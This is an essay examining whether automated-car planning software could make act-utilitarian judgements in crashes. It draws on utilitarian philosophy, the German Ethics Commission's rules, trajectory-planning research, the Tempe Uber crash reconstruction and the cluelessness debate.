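# Can a computer make act utilitarian judgements in split-second driving decisions?

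## The claim that no program can judge every crash case by case

Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if no available alternative would bring about more welfare in that particular case. Welfare here means how well life goes for everyone the act affects. An automated car has software that steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. For more than a decade, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued over what that software should do when a crash is coming and every manoeuvre may hurt somebody. Act utilitarians think it should choose the manoeuvre that does the least harm overall, given the particular crash and the people involved. Critics reply that no computer could work that out, because crashes differ too much from one another, the relevant facts are too many and too subtle, and a crash is over in a second or two.

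Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, presents the theory as a ranking of the worlds that a person's possible acts would lead to. Worlds with more total well-being rank higher, and the total includes every creature that can have well-being, near or far, now or in the distant future. An act is right if it leads to the top world, or to one of those tied for first, and wrong otherwise. Nothing else counts, so a swerve across a solid white line is no worse for being illegal unless the illegality itself hurts people.

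Under rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance or observance would bring about the most welfare. For example, more people might survive if all drivers accepted the rule "never leave your lane to avoid a collision" than if each driver judged for himself when to swerve. A rule utilitarian would then call it right to stay in lane even in the occasional crash where a swerve would have saved a life, while an act utilitarian would call it wrong.

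### Three versions of the objection

The bluntest version of this claim comes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Windsor (2015) interviewed Ameen Barghi and Gregory Pence for *Will your self-driving car be programmed to kill you?* Barghi was a new graduate who had debated on the university's championship-winning Bioethics Bowl team, and Pence led the team and chaired the philosophy department. They started from the trolley problem, in which someone at a railway switch must choose who dies. Barghi distinguished two kinds of utilitarian answer and explained that act utilitarianism requires considering each act separately, which makes every situation a special case. Windsor asked how anyone could program a computer for every such case.

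Pence answered that "a computer cannot be programmed to handle them all." As evidence, he cited the history of casuistry, which he described as an applied Christian ethics, based on St Thomas, that tried to settle every moral problem in medicine in advance. He said it failed because many cases have unique circumstances and medicine keeps changing.

Windsor accepts that computers will be fast enough, so speed plays no part in this claim. He writes that they will be able to reach a reasoned judgement within milliseconds, with time to scan the cars ahead and find the one most likely to survive a collision. He offers no measurement, so he is conceding the point rather than providing evidence for it.

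Barghi's account of the alternative, rule utilitarianism, is also weak. He says it makes every trolley case easy because it only requires counting the people and siding with the majority. But a rule utilitarian would first have to show that general acceptance of this rule does more good than general acceptance of any other, and nobody in the article tries to show this. Counting people is also a poor substitute for act utilitarianism. Eggleston warns against the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" because a few people often have far more at stake than the many. For example, an act utilitarian would graze three cyclists rather than kill one pedestrian, even though counting people favors the cyclists.

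An official version of this claim followed two years later, from a panel of philosophers, lawyers, engineers and industry figures appointed by Germany's transport minister and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published twenty rules in June 2017. Rule 8 deals with genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. The Commission says such decisions depend on the actual situation, including "unpredictable" behaviour by the people in it, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It also says that no standardised assessment of an accident's effects can replace the decision of a responsible driver with the moral capacity to judge. Its legal argument is that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but perhaps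 not culpably. Courts decide that afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account, and such verdicts are hard to turn into instructions written beforehand. The report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, though Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of that act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

"Unquestionable" is a very high standard, and probably no human decision in a fatal crash would meet it. The Commission also has moral objections that would apply even to a perfect computer. Its rule 9 forbids setting one victim off against another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These objections concern what a car ought to do, and only part of rule 8 is relevant to whether a computer could make the act utilitarian judgement at all.

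John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, argued in *The complex problem of building a ‘moral machine’* (2019) that it is unrealistic to expect a car to make an ethical decision that even the most moral human would have no time to make. He also argued that the software in such cars does one narrow task, whereas moral judgement would take general AI, by which he meant the human range of abilities, from conversation to finding things funny. He thought general AI was decades away, if it ever came.

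The argument rests on the premise that only a mind like ours can pick the right manoeuvre, not on the 2019 forecast. An act utilitarian has no reason to accept that premise. Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, held that a man who saves another from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. If the rightness of an act depends on its effects, a machine that understands nothing can still do the right thing. McDermid could answer that telling a pram from a shopping trolley takes a broad understanding of the world. He may be right, but then the difficulty is in finding out the facts, and the planner's lack of a moral sense is irrelevant.

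### What the software does, and a scene to try it on

Many automated cars divide the work into three stages. In the perception stage, the software turns data from cameras and lidar (lasers that measure distance) into a list of objects, such as cars and people, with the position and speed of each. In the prediction stage, it estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds. In the planning stage, a part of the software called the planner compares several trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is a path the car could take over the next few seconds, with its speed at each moment. The planner repeats this many times a second, so it can switch to a better trajectory as the scene changes.

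Any moral judgement the car makes happens inside this loop, mostly in how the planner scores one trajectory against another. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the ethics should start with the mathematics the vehicles run on, because many design choices in that mathematics matter more morally than the trolley problem.

An invented scene, the van example, helps to keep the argument concrete. Its numbers are illustrative. A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street with one lane in each direction. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 14 m ahead, and a cyclist is approaching in the opposite lane. The planner has two options:

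- (A) brake in lane;
- (B) brake and steer left, towards the cyclist.

At 50 km/h the car covers 14 m in about one second. If it brakes in lane, it may still hit the pedestrian, at a speed that depends on how quickly the brakes engage and how well the tyres grip. If it also steers left, it is more likely to miss the pedestrian and more likely to hit the cyclist. Counting the people at risk doesn't help, since there is one on each side. An act utilitarian wants to know how likely each collision is in these particular conditions, and how bad it would be for the person hit.

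McDermid's description of current cars fits option A. He says they avoid accidents if they can and minimise the speed at impact if they can't, and he offers this as the alternative to moral decision-making. But a lower impact speed matters only because it hurts people less, so a planner built this way already acts on a crude estimate of consequences, though it leaves the cyclist out of the comparison.

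### Four claims in one

"No computer could judge that" can mean at least four things, and the three versions above mix them.

- Crashes vary too much for anyone to list them in advance. No engineer has written down an answer for this van, this cyclist and this patch of wet road.
- The car cannot know the facts. The pedestrian may freeze, run on or jump back, and the cyclist may or may not have seen what is happening.
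- Harms do not fit on one scale. A likely broken leg for the pedestrian and a small chance of death for the cyclist are different kinds of thing, and someone has to say how much of one equals how much of the other.
- There is no time. Whatever the right calculation is, the car has about a second to do it and also to brake.

Pence bases the claim on the variety of crashes, and McDermid bases it on the time available. The Commission relies mostly on the lack of facts. It says there are currently no situations in which the technology has all the information it needs to assess an accident's impact reliably, at least not as the textbook cases assume. It also touches on the scale for comparing harms when it describes a dilemma as a choice between two evils that allow no trade-off.

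Any one of the four claims, if fully true, would stop the car from making the judgement. This favours the critic, because the claims are independent and a defender has to answer all of them. But they also need different kinds of evidence. Whether a broken leg and a death can be measured on the same scale is a matter for philosophical argument, while the speed of a processor and how well a camera sees in the rain have to be tested.

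### Why variety alone proves nothing

A calculator with an eight-digit display can add any two numbers that fit on it. There are about ten thousand trillion such pairs. The calculator adds the digits column by column, carrying where needed. This method works even on pairs that nobody has typed in before, so engineers didn't need to store the sums.

Pence describes casuistry as a list of answers. Its failure is a good reason not to write a list of crashes, but it gives us little reason to give up on act utilitarianism, which applies one test to every case. Eggleston notes that "Maximize well-being" is the theory's only rule. That rule may well give a different answer for each crash, just as the rules of addition give different answers for different sums. Roughly, the car would work out who might be hurt by each available manoeuvre, how badly and with what probability, add up the results, and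 take the manoeuvre with the smallest total. The same method applies to the van example and to a deer on a motorway.

One of the Commission's own examples supports the same conclusion, though the Commission does not use it that way. Its rule 7 puts the protection of people before the protection of property. Its commentary admits that this can go wrong, because the damaged property may be a road tanker that spills its oil, or part of a large city's power supply, and people may be harmed as a result. The Commission concludes that the scenarios are so diverse that no general rule can normalise them all. That is true, but it is an objection to general rules. The remedy the Commission describes is to estimate the consequences of the property damage, including any resulting injuries, which is case-by-case judgement. It kept the simple rule because it thought that this estimate was not yet technically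 feasible, for lack of information.

A serious objection to the calculator comparison is that addition takes two numbers, known in advance, while nobody can say in advance what inputs a harm calculation needs. In the van example, the inputs start with speeds, distances and road grip, but it may also matter that the pedestrian is carrying a baby, that the cyclist has no helmet, or that a second child is about to follow the first. The software can account for the tanker only if it identifies it as a tanker and has information about what tankers carry. Act utilitarianism makes the problem worse because it counts every effect on anyone at any time. Pence's remark that medicine keeps changing applies too, since a method that engineers wrote before electric scooters were common leaves them out until somebody adds them. The open-endedness that made the list unworkable may therefore remain in the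 calculation's inputs.

This reply correctly identifies the difficulty, but a method that lacks some inputs is still more useful than an incomplete list, which offers nothing for a crash that is not on it. A planner that cannot tell a tanker from a milk lorry will still choose well in most crashes, because most involve neither and speed at impact matters in nearly all of them. Engineers can try to measure how much the missing information worsens its choices. However, the planner returns an answer even when a fact it failed to register would have reversed its choice, and nothing marks those cases.

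One could also reduce the inputs on principle, by counting only some consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible view, proximate consequentialism, on which an act's rightness depends only on the consequences it directly causes, not on effects that arise through coincidence or someone else's later free choice. The car would then not have to predict most later effects. But the entry also says that nobody seems to have developed the view and that it departs a long way from the tradition, so an engineer who counts only the injuries in the crash itself is approximating act utilitarianism. The approximation is probably good, because those injuries make up most of the foreseeable difference between option A and option B.

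What remains of the claim about variety, then, is a claim about facts: can the car find out enough of the ones that matter?

### The standard and the procedure

Long before there were cars, utilitarians faced the objection that nobody has time to calculate an act's effects on the general happiness before acting. Mill replies that one might as well say nobody can live by Christianity because there is no time to read both Testaments before each decision. He argues that people have had all of human history to learn how actions tend to turn out. He compares this to sailors, who go to sea with the Nautical Almanack (the tables of star positions they steer by) "ready calculated".

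This reply relies on a distinction that later philosophers drew more sharply. A standard of rightness is what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose, and the two may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but the golfer doesn't calculate the forces. It also quotes Bentham, the founder of the utilitarian school, who did not expect anyone to go through his calculus before every moral judgement.

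Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction to answer a family of objections. Critics had argued that act utilitarianism must be false because people get into practical trouble or paradox when they try to apply it. In a Polish version of the argument, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), Bales gives their best example. If a man is drowning and I sit down to compare the benefits of helping and not helping, I have in effect already chosen not to help. A stronger version of the objection ends in a regress. I can do A or B, but calculating which is better is itself an act, C, so I must first ask whether to do A, B or C. Asking that is a further act, D, and so on without end. Bales replies that these objections show, at most, that act utilitarianism is a bad procedure in some circumstances, which leaves open whether it is correct about what makes acts right.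 He says explicitly that he is not trying to prove the theory true.

Given this distinction, a car that cannot calculate in time is no evidence against act utilitarianism. But the distinction doesn't show that the car can make the judgement, and Mill's almanac might even suggest that the car shouldn't try and should instead follow rules worked out in advance. R. M. Hare later built a two-level account of moral thinking on this idea. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, likewise argues that those who judge by consequences should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

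However, the usual reasons for that advice are about people. Eggleston notes that calculating is slow and tedious, that people resolve uncertain predictions in their own favour, and that they can no longer rely on one another when everyone treats each moment as a fresh chance to maximise utility. A computer does not find calculation tedious and has no life of its own to protect, although its maker may prefer to protect the customer in the driving seat. The regress is also less of a problem for a computer, since engineers can fix the length of the calculation in advance. But the worry about reliance still applies. The cyclist in the van example rides where she does because she expects oncoming cars to keep to their lane, and cars that might swerve at any moment would change how everyone rides.

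### What would count as success

Whether a computer can make the judgement also depends on how good the judgement has to be, and one might set that standard at any of three levels.

The highest standard is the true optimum, the manoeuvre that would lead to the most welfare once every later effect is counted. In Eggleston's terms, the car must determine whether W(A) or W(B) is better. Nobody can check the answer even afterwards, because only one of the two worlds ever comes about. If Pence means that a computer cannot find the true optimum in every crash, he is surely right, but no human driver can find it reliably either, since some of the effects may lie decades away.

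Another standard is the best choice on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Her act was wrong judged by its actual consequences, but right judged by what she could reasonably expect. Utilitarians disagree about which verdict matters, but an engineer can only aim for the second kind. For a car, that means choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible result's probability times its severity. It is still ambiguous whether "the evidence" means what the agent noticed or what the agent could have noticed. In the encyclopedia's example of this, Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he was not paying attention. Similarly, if the pedestrian's feet were visible under the van for half a second and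 the perception software missed them, the planner may have made the best choice on the data it received, but a worse one than the camera images allowed.

The lowest standard is to do better than a human driver. The Commission uses this standard for licensing in its rule 2, which permits automated systems only if they promise at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving. Because the rule tests the overall balance of risks, a fleet could pass by never driving drunk or tired and still choose badly whenever a pedestrian and a cyclist were both in the way.

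The critics disagree about whether a human driver can exercise judgement in the last second before a crash, which affects how well a program must do to match one. The Commission's rule 8 contrasts the machine with a responsible driver who can take in the situation and judge it. McDermid says that in most real accidents the driver has no time to judge anything. If he is right, the driver in the van example brakes or swerves by reflex, and a planner with even a rough estimate of the two risks has a fair chance of choosing better.

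## Gathering the facts and predicting what each manoeuvre would do

Even a rough estimate of the two risks requires facts about the road and the people on it. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, shows how quickly the list of relevant facts grows. In his example, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which will probably end in a severe crash but avoids one if the bus returns to its lane in time. Goodall asks whether it matters if the bus is empty or has one, two or three passengers, and whether they are adults or children. He puts these questions to people who want to govern cars by fixed rules, but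 they are at least as hard for an act utilitarian to answer.

### Facts a car can measure, estimate or only guess

Cars measure some of these facts well. Lidar, radar and cameras give the position, speed and rough size of anything in plain view. Seat sensors show how many people are on board and whether they are wearing seat belts. The task is easier still for Nuro's driverless delivery vehicles, because they can travel with nobody inside. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, Nuro says that such a vehicle can put the safety of people outside it ahead of its contents in an unavoidable collision.

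The car has to estimate other facts, such as road grip, which greatly affects the speed of a collision. Suppose the brakes in the van example take 0.3 seconds to engage. On a dry road, where the car can slow by 8 m/s every second, it reaches the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. On a wet road, where it can slow by only 5 m/s every second, it reaches her at about 35 km/h. The car can't measure grip directly before it brakes, but it can make a reasonable estimate from rain, temperature and its last few stops.

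The facts to gather also include a person's age, at least roughly. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* reports a view that telling young from old, or male from female, will depend on vehicles and roadside equipment sharing data, which is a decade or more away. That seems right for someone's exact age but too pessimistic for telling a small child from an adult, since height alone helps.

The car's sensors also can't detect some relevant facts, such as whether a pedestrian has brittle bones, whether the people in an oncoming car are wearing belts, or how many passengers are behind a bus's tinted windows. The planner doesn't need some of these. If every bus passenger runs the same risk in a given collision, the expected number of injuries is that risk times the expected number of passengers. The planner can therefore use the average number of passengers for that route at that hour and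 lose nothing, given the evidence available. It will undercount a full bus and overcount an empty one, as would a human driver who couldn't see inside.

Engineers also leave out some facts deliberately. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp exclude age, gender and quality of life from their planner, partly because ethics committees and the law in many countries require it. An act utilitarian would want at least age included, because old people's bones break more easily and young people have more years to lose.

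### Why somebody ran into the road

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, thinks that people are better than cars at picking up facts about who is to blame for a danger. In his main example, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and she can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen says she should not steer, because the three created the danger by their recklessness and the man did nothing. If the three were instead marathon runners whom misleading signs had sent the wrong way, and who had every reason to think the road was closed, he says she should steer towards the man. The three would also be blameless if they were fleeing from a terrorist attack.

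A car's sensors would register much the same thing in each case, namely three people coming over a wall or barrier at a run. Kauppinen says telling the cases apart takes "sophisticated mind-reading capabilities", which people have, though they make mistakes, but cars will lack for the foreseeable future.

This is a serious problem for a car that has to share out risk according to responsibility, but much less of one for act utilitarianism, which counts the three lives the same however they came to be in the road. Kauppinen more or less grants this, saying that if minimising harm were the only relevant principle, the programming "might be feasible with conceivable near future technology". (His version of the principle ignores harms that are trivial next to the others at stake, so it isn't pure act utilitarianism, but it needs the same kinds of fact.) Geisslinger and colleagues want their planner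 to take account of responsibility, partly by checking whether a road user has broken a traffic rule. The reckless students and the lost runners would probably look alike on that test.

Motive still matters indirectly to an act utilitarian, because it helps to predict what someone will do next. A man running from an attacker will probably keep running, while someone who stepped out looking at his phone may freeze when he notices the car. Intentions are hard to read even with plenty of time. Goodall describes a project at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that fitted ordinary cars with sensors to record near crashes. Some drivers approached a stationary queue at speed and switched into an empty turning lane at the last moment. They were in no trouble, but their sensor data often looked just like data from a near crash, and the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for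 signs of alarm to tell the two apart.

### Sampling trajectories and predicting movement

A planner cannot consider every possible path, so it generates a limited number and compares them. Geisslinger and colleagues describe the car's position by its distance along the road and its distance to one side of a reference line. Planners of this kind typically draw smooth curves from the car's current position and speed to a grid of possible later positions and speeds. One curve might end in the same lane at half the speed, and another a metre to the left at the same speed.

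The planner then needs a prediction of where everyone else will be. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path from their recent movement, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it at each future moment. The software lays the car's outline over that spread to get the probability of a collision at each point along each trajectory, then multiplies this by an estimate of how bad the collision would be. It takes the highest result as the risk that the trajectory poses to that road user, because adding up the results for successive moments would count one collision several times.

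The software next sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. It considers a trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only when nothing better is available. It picks the trajectory that scores lowest on the cost function from the best level that isn't empty, follows it for one time step, and starts again. The cost function combines several ethical principles besides total harm, so this isn't an act utilitarian planner, though one could use the same method.

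The shape of the prediction can matter as much as its accuracy. In the van example, suppose the car hits the pedestrian if she is within 1.2 m of the middle of the car when it reaches her, and that option B moves the middle of the car 1.6 m to the left. Suppose also that she is equally likely to do one of two things. She may freeze about a metre to the right of the car's original line, or run on to about a metre to the left of it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each case. (All of these numbers are illustrative.) The chance of hitting her is then:

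| | She freezes | She runs on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B: brake and steer left | almost 0% | 98% | 49% |

A single bell curve with the same average and spread would have its peak on the car's original line, where she is very unlikely to be, and would give option B an overall risk of about 35%. Many newer prediction models therefore return several possible paths, each with its own probability.

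Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, tried to improve on the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues. They gave the prediction network an attention module, which lets it give more weight to the relevant parts of a road user's past movement, and they added a utilitarian term to the cost function. The car completed 77.95% of 2,000 simulated scenarios, up from 70.70%, and total harm on their scale fell from 22.35 to 18.16. But harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that they gave the utilitarian term too much weight. Because they changed the predictor and the cost function together, the totals don't show how much of the gain came from better prediction.

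### Deciding when the true state is hidden

Brookings identifies the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, as the most likely mathematical model for such cars. The car cannot see the state of the world completely, so it holds a belief, which is a list of the possible states with a probability for each. Each new sensor reading and each action the car takes changes the probabilities. The car chooses the action with the best expected result over the whole list, including the value of whatever it will learn along the way. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future.

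In the van example, the hidden state is whether the pedestrian will freeze or run on, and the belief starts at 50% for each. Suppose the camera shows her leaning forward. If 80% of people about to run on lean forward, but only 20% of those about to freeze do, the probability that she will run on rises from 50% to 80%. Option A still has a 75% chance of hitting her, but option B now has about a 78% chance. Steering has gone from clearly better for her to slightly worse, even without counting the risk to the cyclist.

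The same method applies before anyone appears. A parked van may have somebody behind it, and a planner that includes this possibility in its belief has a reason to slow down while passing. *Trust and Cooperation* makes a similar point about a standard dilemma in which a car must kill either pedestrians or its own passengers. The paper identifies an "upstream decision point", where the road narrowed and the car's speed became excessive, and says that slowing down there had the best expected result. If the car in the van example had been doing 30 km/h, on the same braking assumptions it would have stopped in about 7 m on a dry road and 10 m on a wet one, short of the pedestrian who stepped out 14 m ahead. But a car that crawled past every parked van would delay a lot of people, and an act utilitarian has to count that as well.

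### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

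| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
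| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from the woman's measured speed that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

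When the software recognised the emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms might otherwise have set off violent manoeuvres. Even after the delay, the system was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). By my simplest calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition, after a 0.3-second lag, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 27 mph (43 km/h).

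The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for switching off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

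In the Tempe crash, the sensors had followed something across the road for more than four seconds, but the software discarded the record of its movement because it kept changing the object's classification. The crash therefore does not prove that a computer can't establish the facts, though it is sometimes taken as proof. A POMDP belief would have kept "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian" as possibilities and used the same track for all three. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a crash.

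### Perception and prediction in 2025 and 2026

A more recent crash closely resembles the van example. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the software detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that the injuries were minor. US regulators opened an investigation, partly into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school. If Waymo's account is right, the software detected the child promptly, and the remaining question is how fast the robotaxi should have been going as it passed the parked car.

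Xinyue Li and colleagues nevertheless found a worrying weakness when they tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images for *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025). The proportion of children the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults. An act utilitarian would consider these errors especially serious, because children have the most life ahead of them. These were research models working from single images. A robotaxi also has lidar and sees the same child many times a second, so its miss rate is probably much lower.

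Darkness mainly affects cameras, because lidar supplies its own light. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found in 2022 that automatic braking for pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter but made no detectable difference on unlit roads at night. In 2025 it reported that reflective strips on a dummy's clothing interfered with pedestrian detection in two of the three car models it tested in the dark. Those were ordinary cars with driver assistance, which have far fewer sensors than a robotaxi.

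Prediction is harder to grade. Researchers often let a model make six guesses about where a road user will go and score only the closest one, so a model scores well if any of its guesses is close to the right path. A planner that weighs harms also needs accurate probabilities. In the van example, a model that listed both of the pedestrian's possible paths would score well whether it gave "runs on" a probability of 50% or 80%, but the choice between A and B could depend on that probability.

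### Can a car tell that it faces a dilemma?

Some researchers think the discussion rests on a situation that a car could never identify. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues call trolley dilemmas too contrived to be useful in practice and say they should not inform engineering or policy. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* summarises the sceptics' argument that trolley problems are unlikely on real roads, difficult to detect, and too hard to control or respond to reliably.

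The rarity of true dilemmas makes the detection problem worse. Suppose, again for illustration, that one emergency in 10,000 is a true dilemma, and that a very good detector catches 99% of dilemmas and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million emergencies, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. A car that swerved at every flag would swerve needlessly about 99 times in 100. False alarms are already a problem with existing technology. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* notes that emergency braking and steering systems occasionally detect objects that don't exist. Uber's one-second delay was an attempt to deal with false alarms.

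A car that has enough time and grip to choose which of two people to hit will often have enough to miss both. When it can't miss both, it may not be able to steer accurately enough to carry out the choice reliably.

I think this is a good argument against building a separate dilemma mode, which some designs have. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura, Chauvier and colleagues (2020) propose that at each step the car should check every available action against three duties: protect its passengers, protect other road users, and obey traffic regulations. If every action breaks at least one duty, the car switches to ethical deliberation, and a false detection could trigger that switch.

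But a planner that minimises expected harm never has to establish that it is in a dilemma, because it compares trajectories in the same way on an empty road, behind a parked van and in the last second before a crash. It treats an uncertain detection as a probability. If there is only a 10% chance that the shape ahead is a person, the planner gives the harm of hitting it a tenth of the weight it would give if it were certain, which makes swerving towards a real cyclist worse by comparison. It represents poor control as a wider spread of possible outcomes. When the spread is so wide that the choice hardly affects who gets hurt, the options have nearly the same expected harm, so choosing the wrong one adds little expected harm.

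*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), also by Goodall, comes to a similar view. It accepts that trolley cases wrongly assume known outcomes and perfect knowledge of the surroundings, but adds that a vehicle's behaviour can have an ethical component even without immediate danger. How much room to leave a cyclist while overtaking is a choice about who bears a small risk, and cars make such choices all day. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, goes further. He rejects what he calls the Not Going to Happen Argument and holds that trolley cases themselves can inform the ethics of automated vehicles.

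The detection argument still leaves the expected-harm planner dependent on the accuracy of its probabilities, and engineers have very few real crashes of this kind to check them against.

### Consequences after the crash

So far we have considered only injuries, but later effects count too, and some are easy to predict on average. A death usually means years of grief for several people and the loss of whatever the victim would have gone on to do. The car can allow for this without knowing the family, by giving a death more weight relative to a broken leg than it would if only the harm to the victim counted.

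Public trust is harder to include. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes a study in which 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill 10 pedestrians. Approval dropped significantly when the researchers asked people about buying or riding in such a car themselves. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a trade-off between machines that try to maximise collective welfare and machines that people will adopt. If automated cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, a manoeuvre that saves one life but deters thousands of buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

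Most crashes will have no such effect, but a few might. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, but nobody could have predicted either in the second before the crash.

James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that this kind of ignorance is everywhere and fatal to the theory. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Acts that determine who lives and who is born have effects for centuries, and these are likely to outweigh anything the agent could have foreseen. We therefore have almost no idea which of our acts have the best consequences. The argument applies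 to traffic too. Even a car that brakes and hits nobody delays the drivers behind it. If getting home a minute later changes when one couple conceives a child, a different person is born, with different descendants.

The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Saving the pedestrian might lead to a future tyrant, but so might saving the cyclist, and if we have no reason to think either more likely, these possibilities don't affect expected welfare. Lenman objects that this treats possibilities as equally probable merely because we know nothing about them, a principle that leads to contradictions depending on how one divides the possibilities up. He adds that even if the reply works, the foreseeable effects give only a very weak reason to act. He compares this to a commander choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings, knowing only that one of them would result in a dog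 breaking its leg.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends a limited version of the reply. In what she calls simple cases, every far-fetched story about one act has a matching story about the other, and it is reasonable to treat the two as cancelling out. The choice then depends on the foreseeable difference, however small it is compared with the unknown effects. In complex cases, there are real reasons to expect lasting effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them against each other, so she does not think they can be treated as cancelling out.

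The distant effects of choosing between A and B look like a simple case. Nothing suggests that the pedestrian's descendants will do the world more good than the cyclist's, so the planner can ignore both and compare the injuries. Lenman's conclusion may still be correct about which manoeuvre would actually have the best consequences, but human drivers can't know that either.

Unlike human drivers, thousands of self-driving cars run the same software. When engineers decide how readily the whole fleet should swerve, they influence how cyclists ride, whether people buy the cars and how soon humans stop driving. Each of these effects has sensible arguments on both sides, which don't obviously cancel. So complex cluelessness mostly affects the engineers, who have months to think about it, rather than the planner in the last second before a crash.

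## Putting a number on harm and comparing the options

In the last second before a crash, then, the planner needs only the foreseeable injuries: a short list for each trajectory, with a probability for each item. It also needs to know how bad each one would be. Goodall combined the two in a formula that he described as primitive:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, and x is any one of them. The severity of that outcome is s(x), and P(x|X) is the probability that it happens if the car takes the trajectory. The planner multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds up the results (Σ) to get the trajectory's expected harm.

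In Goodall's bridge example, leaving the bridge and hitting the oncoming bus head-on have one outcome each, so the expected harm of each is the severity of that crash. If the car tries to squeeze past the bus, either the bus returns to its lane and nobody gets hurt, or the corners of the two vehicles collide, which Goodall notes is more likely to injure people than a full frontal crash. If this corner crash were three times as bad as the head-on one, squeezing past would be better than the head-on crash only if the bus had more than a two-in-three chance of returning to its lane. Goodall considers its return unlikely, so the car should not try. Whether leaving the bridge is better than hitting the bus depends on how many people the bus is likely to be carrying.

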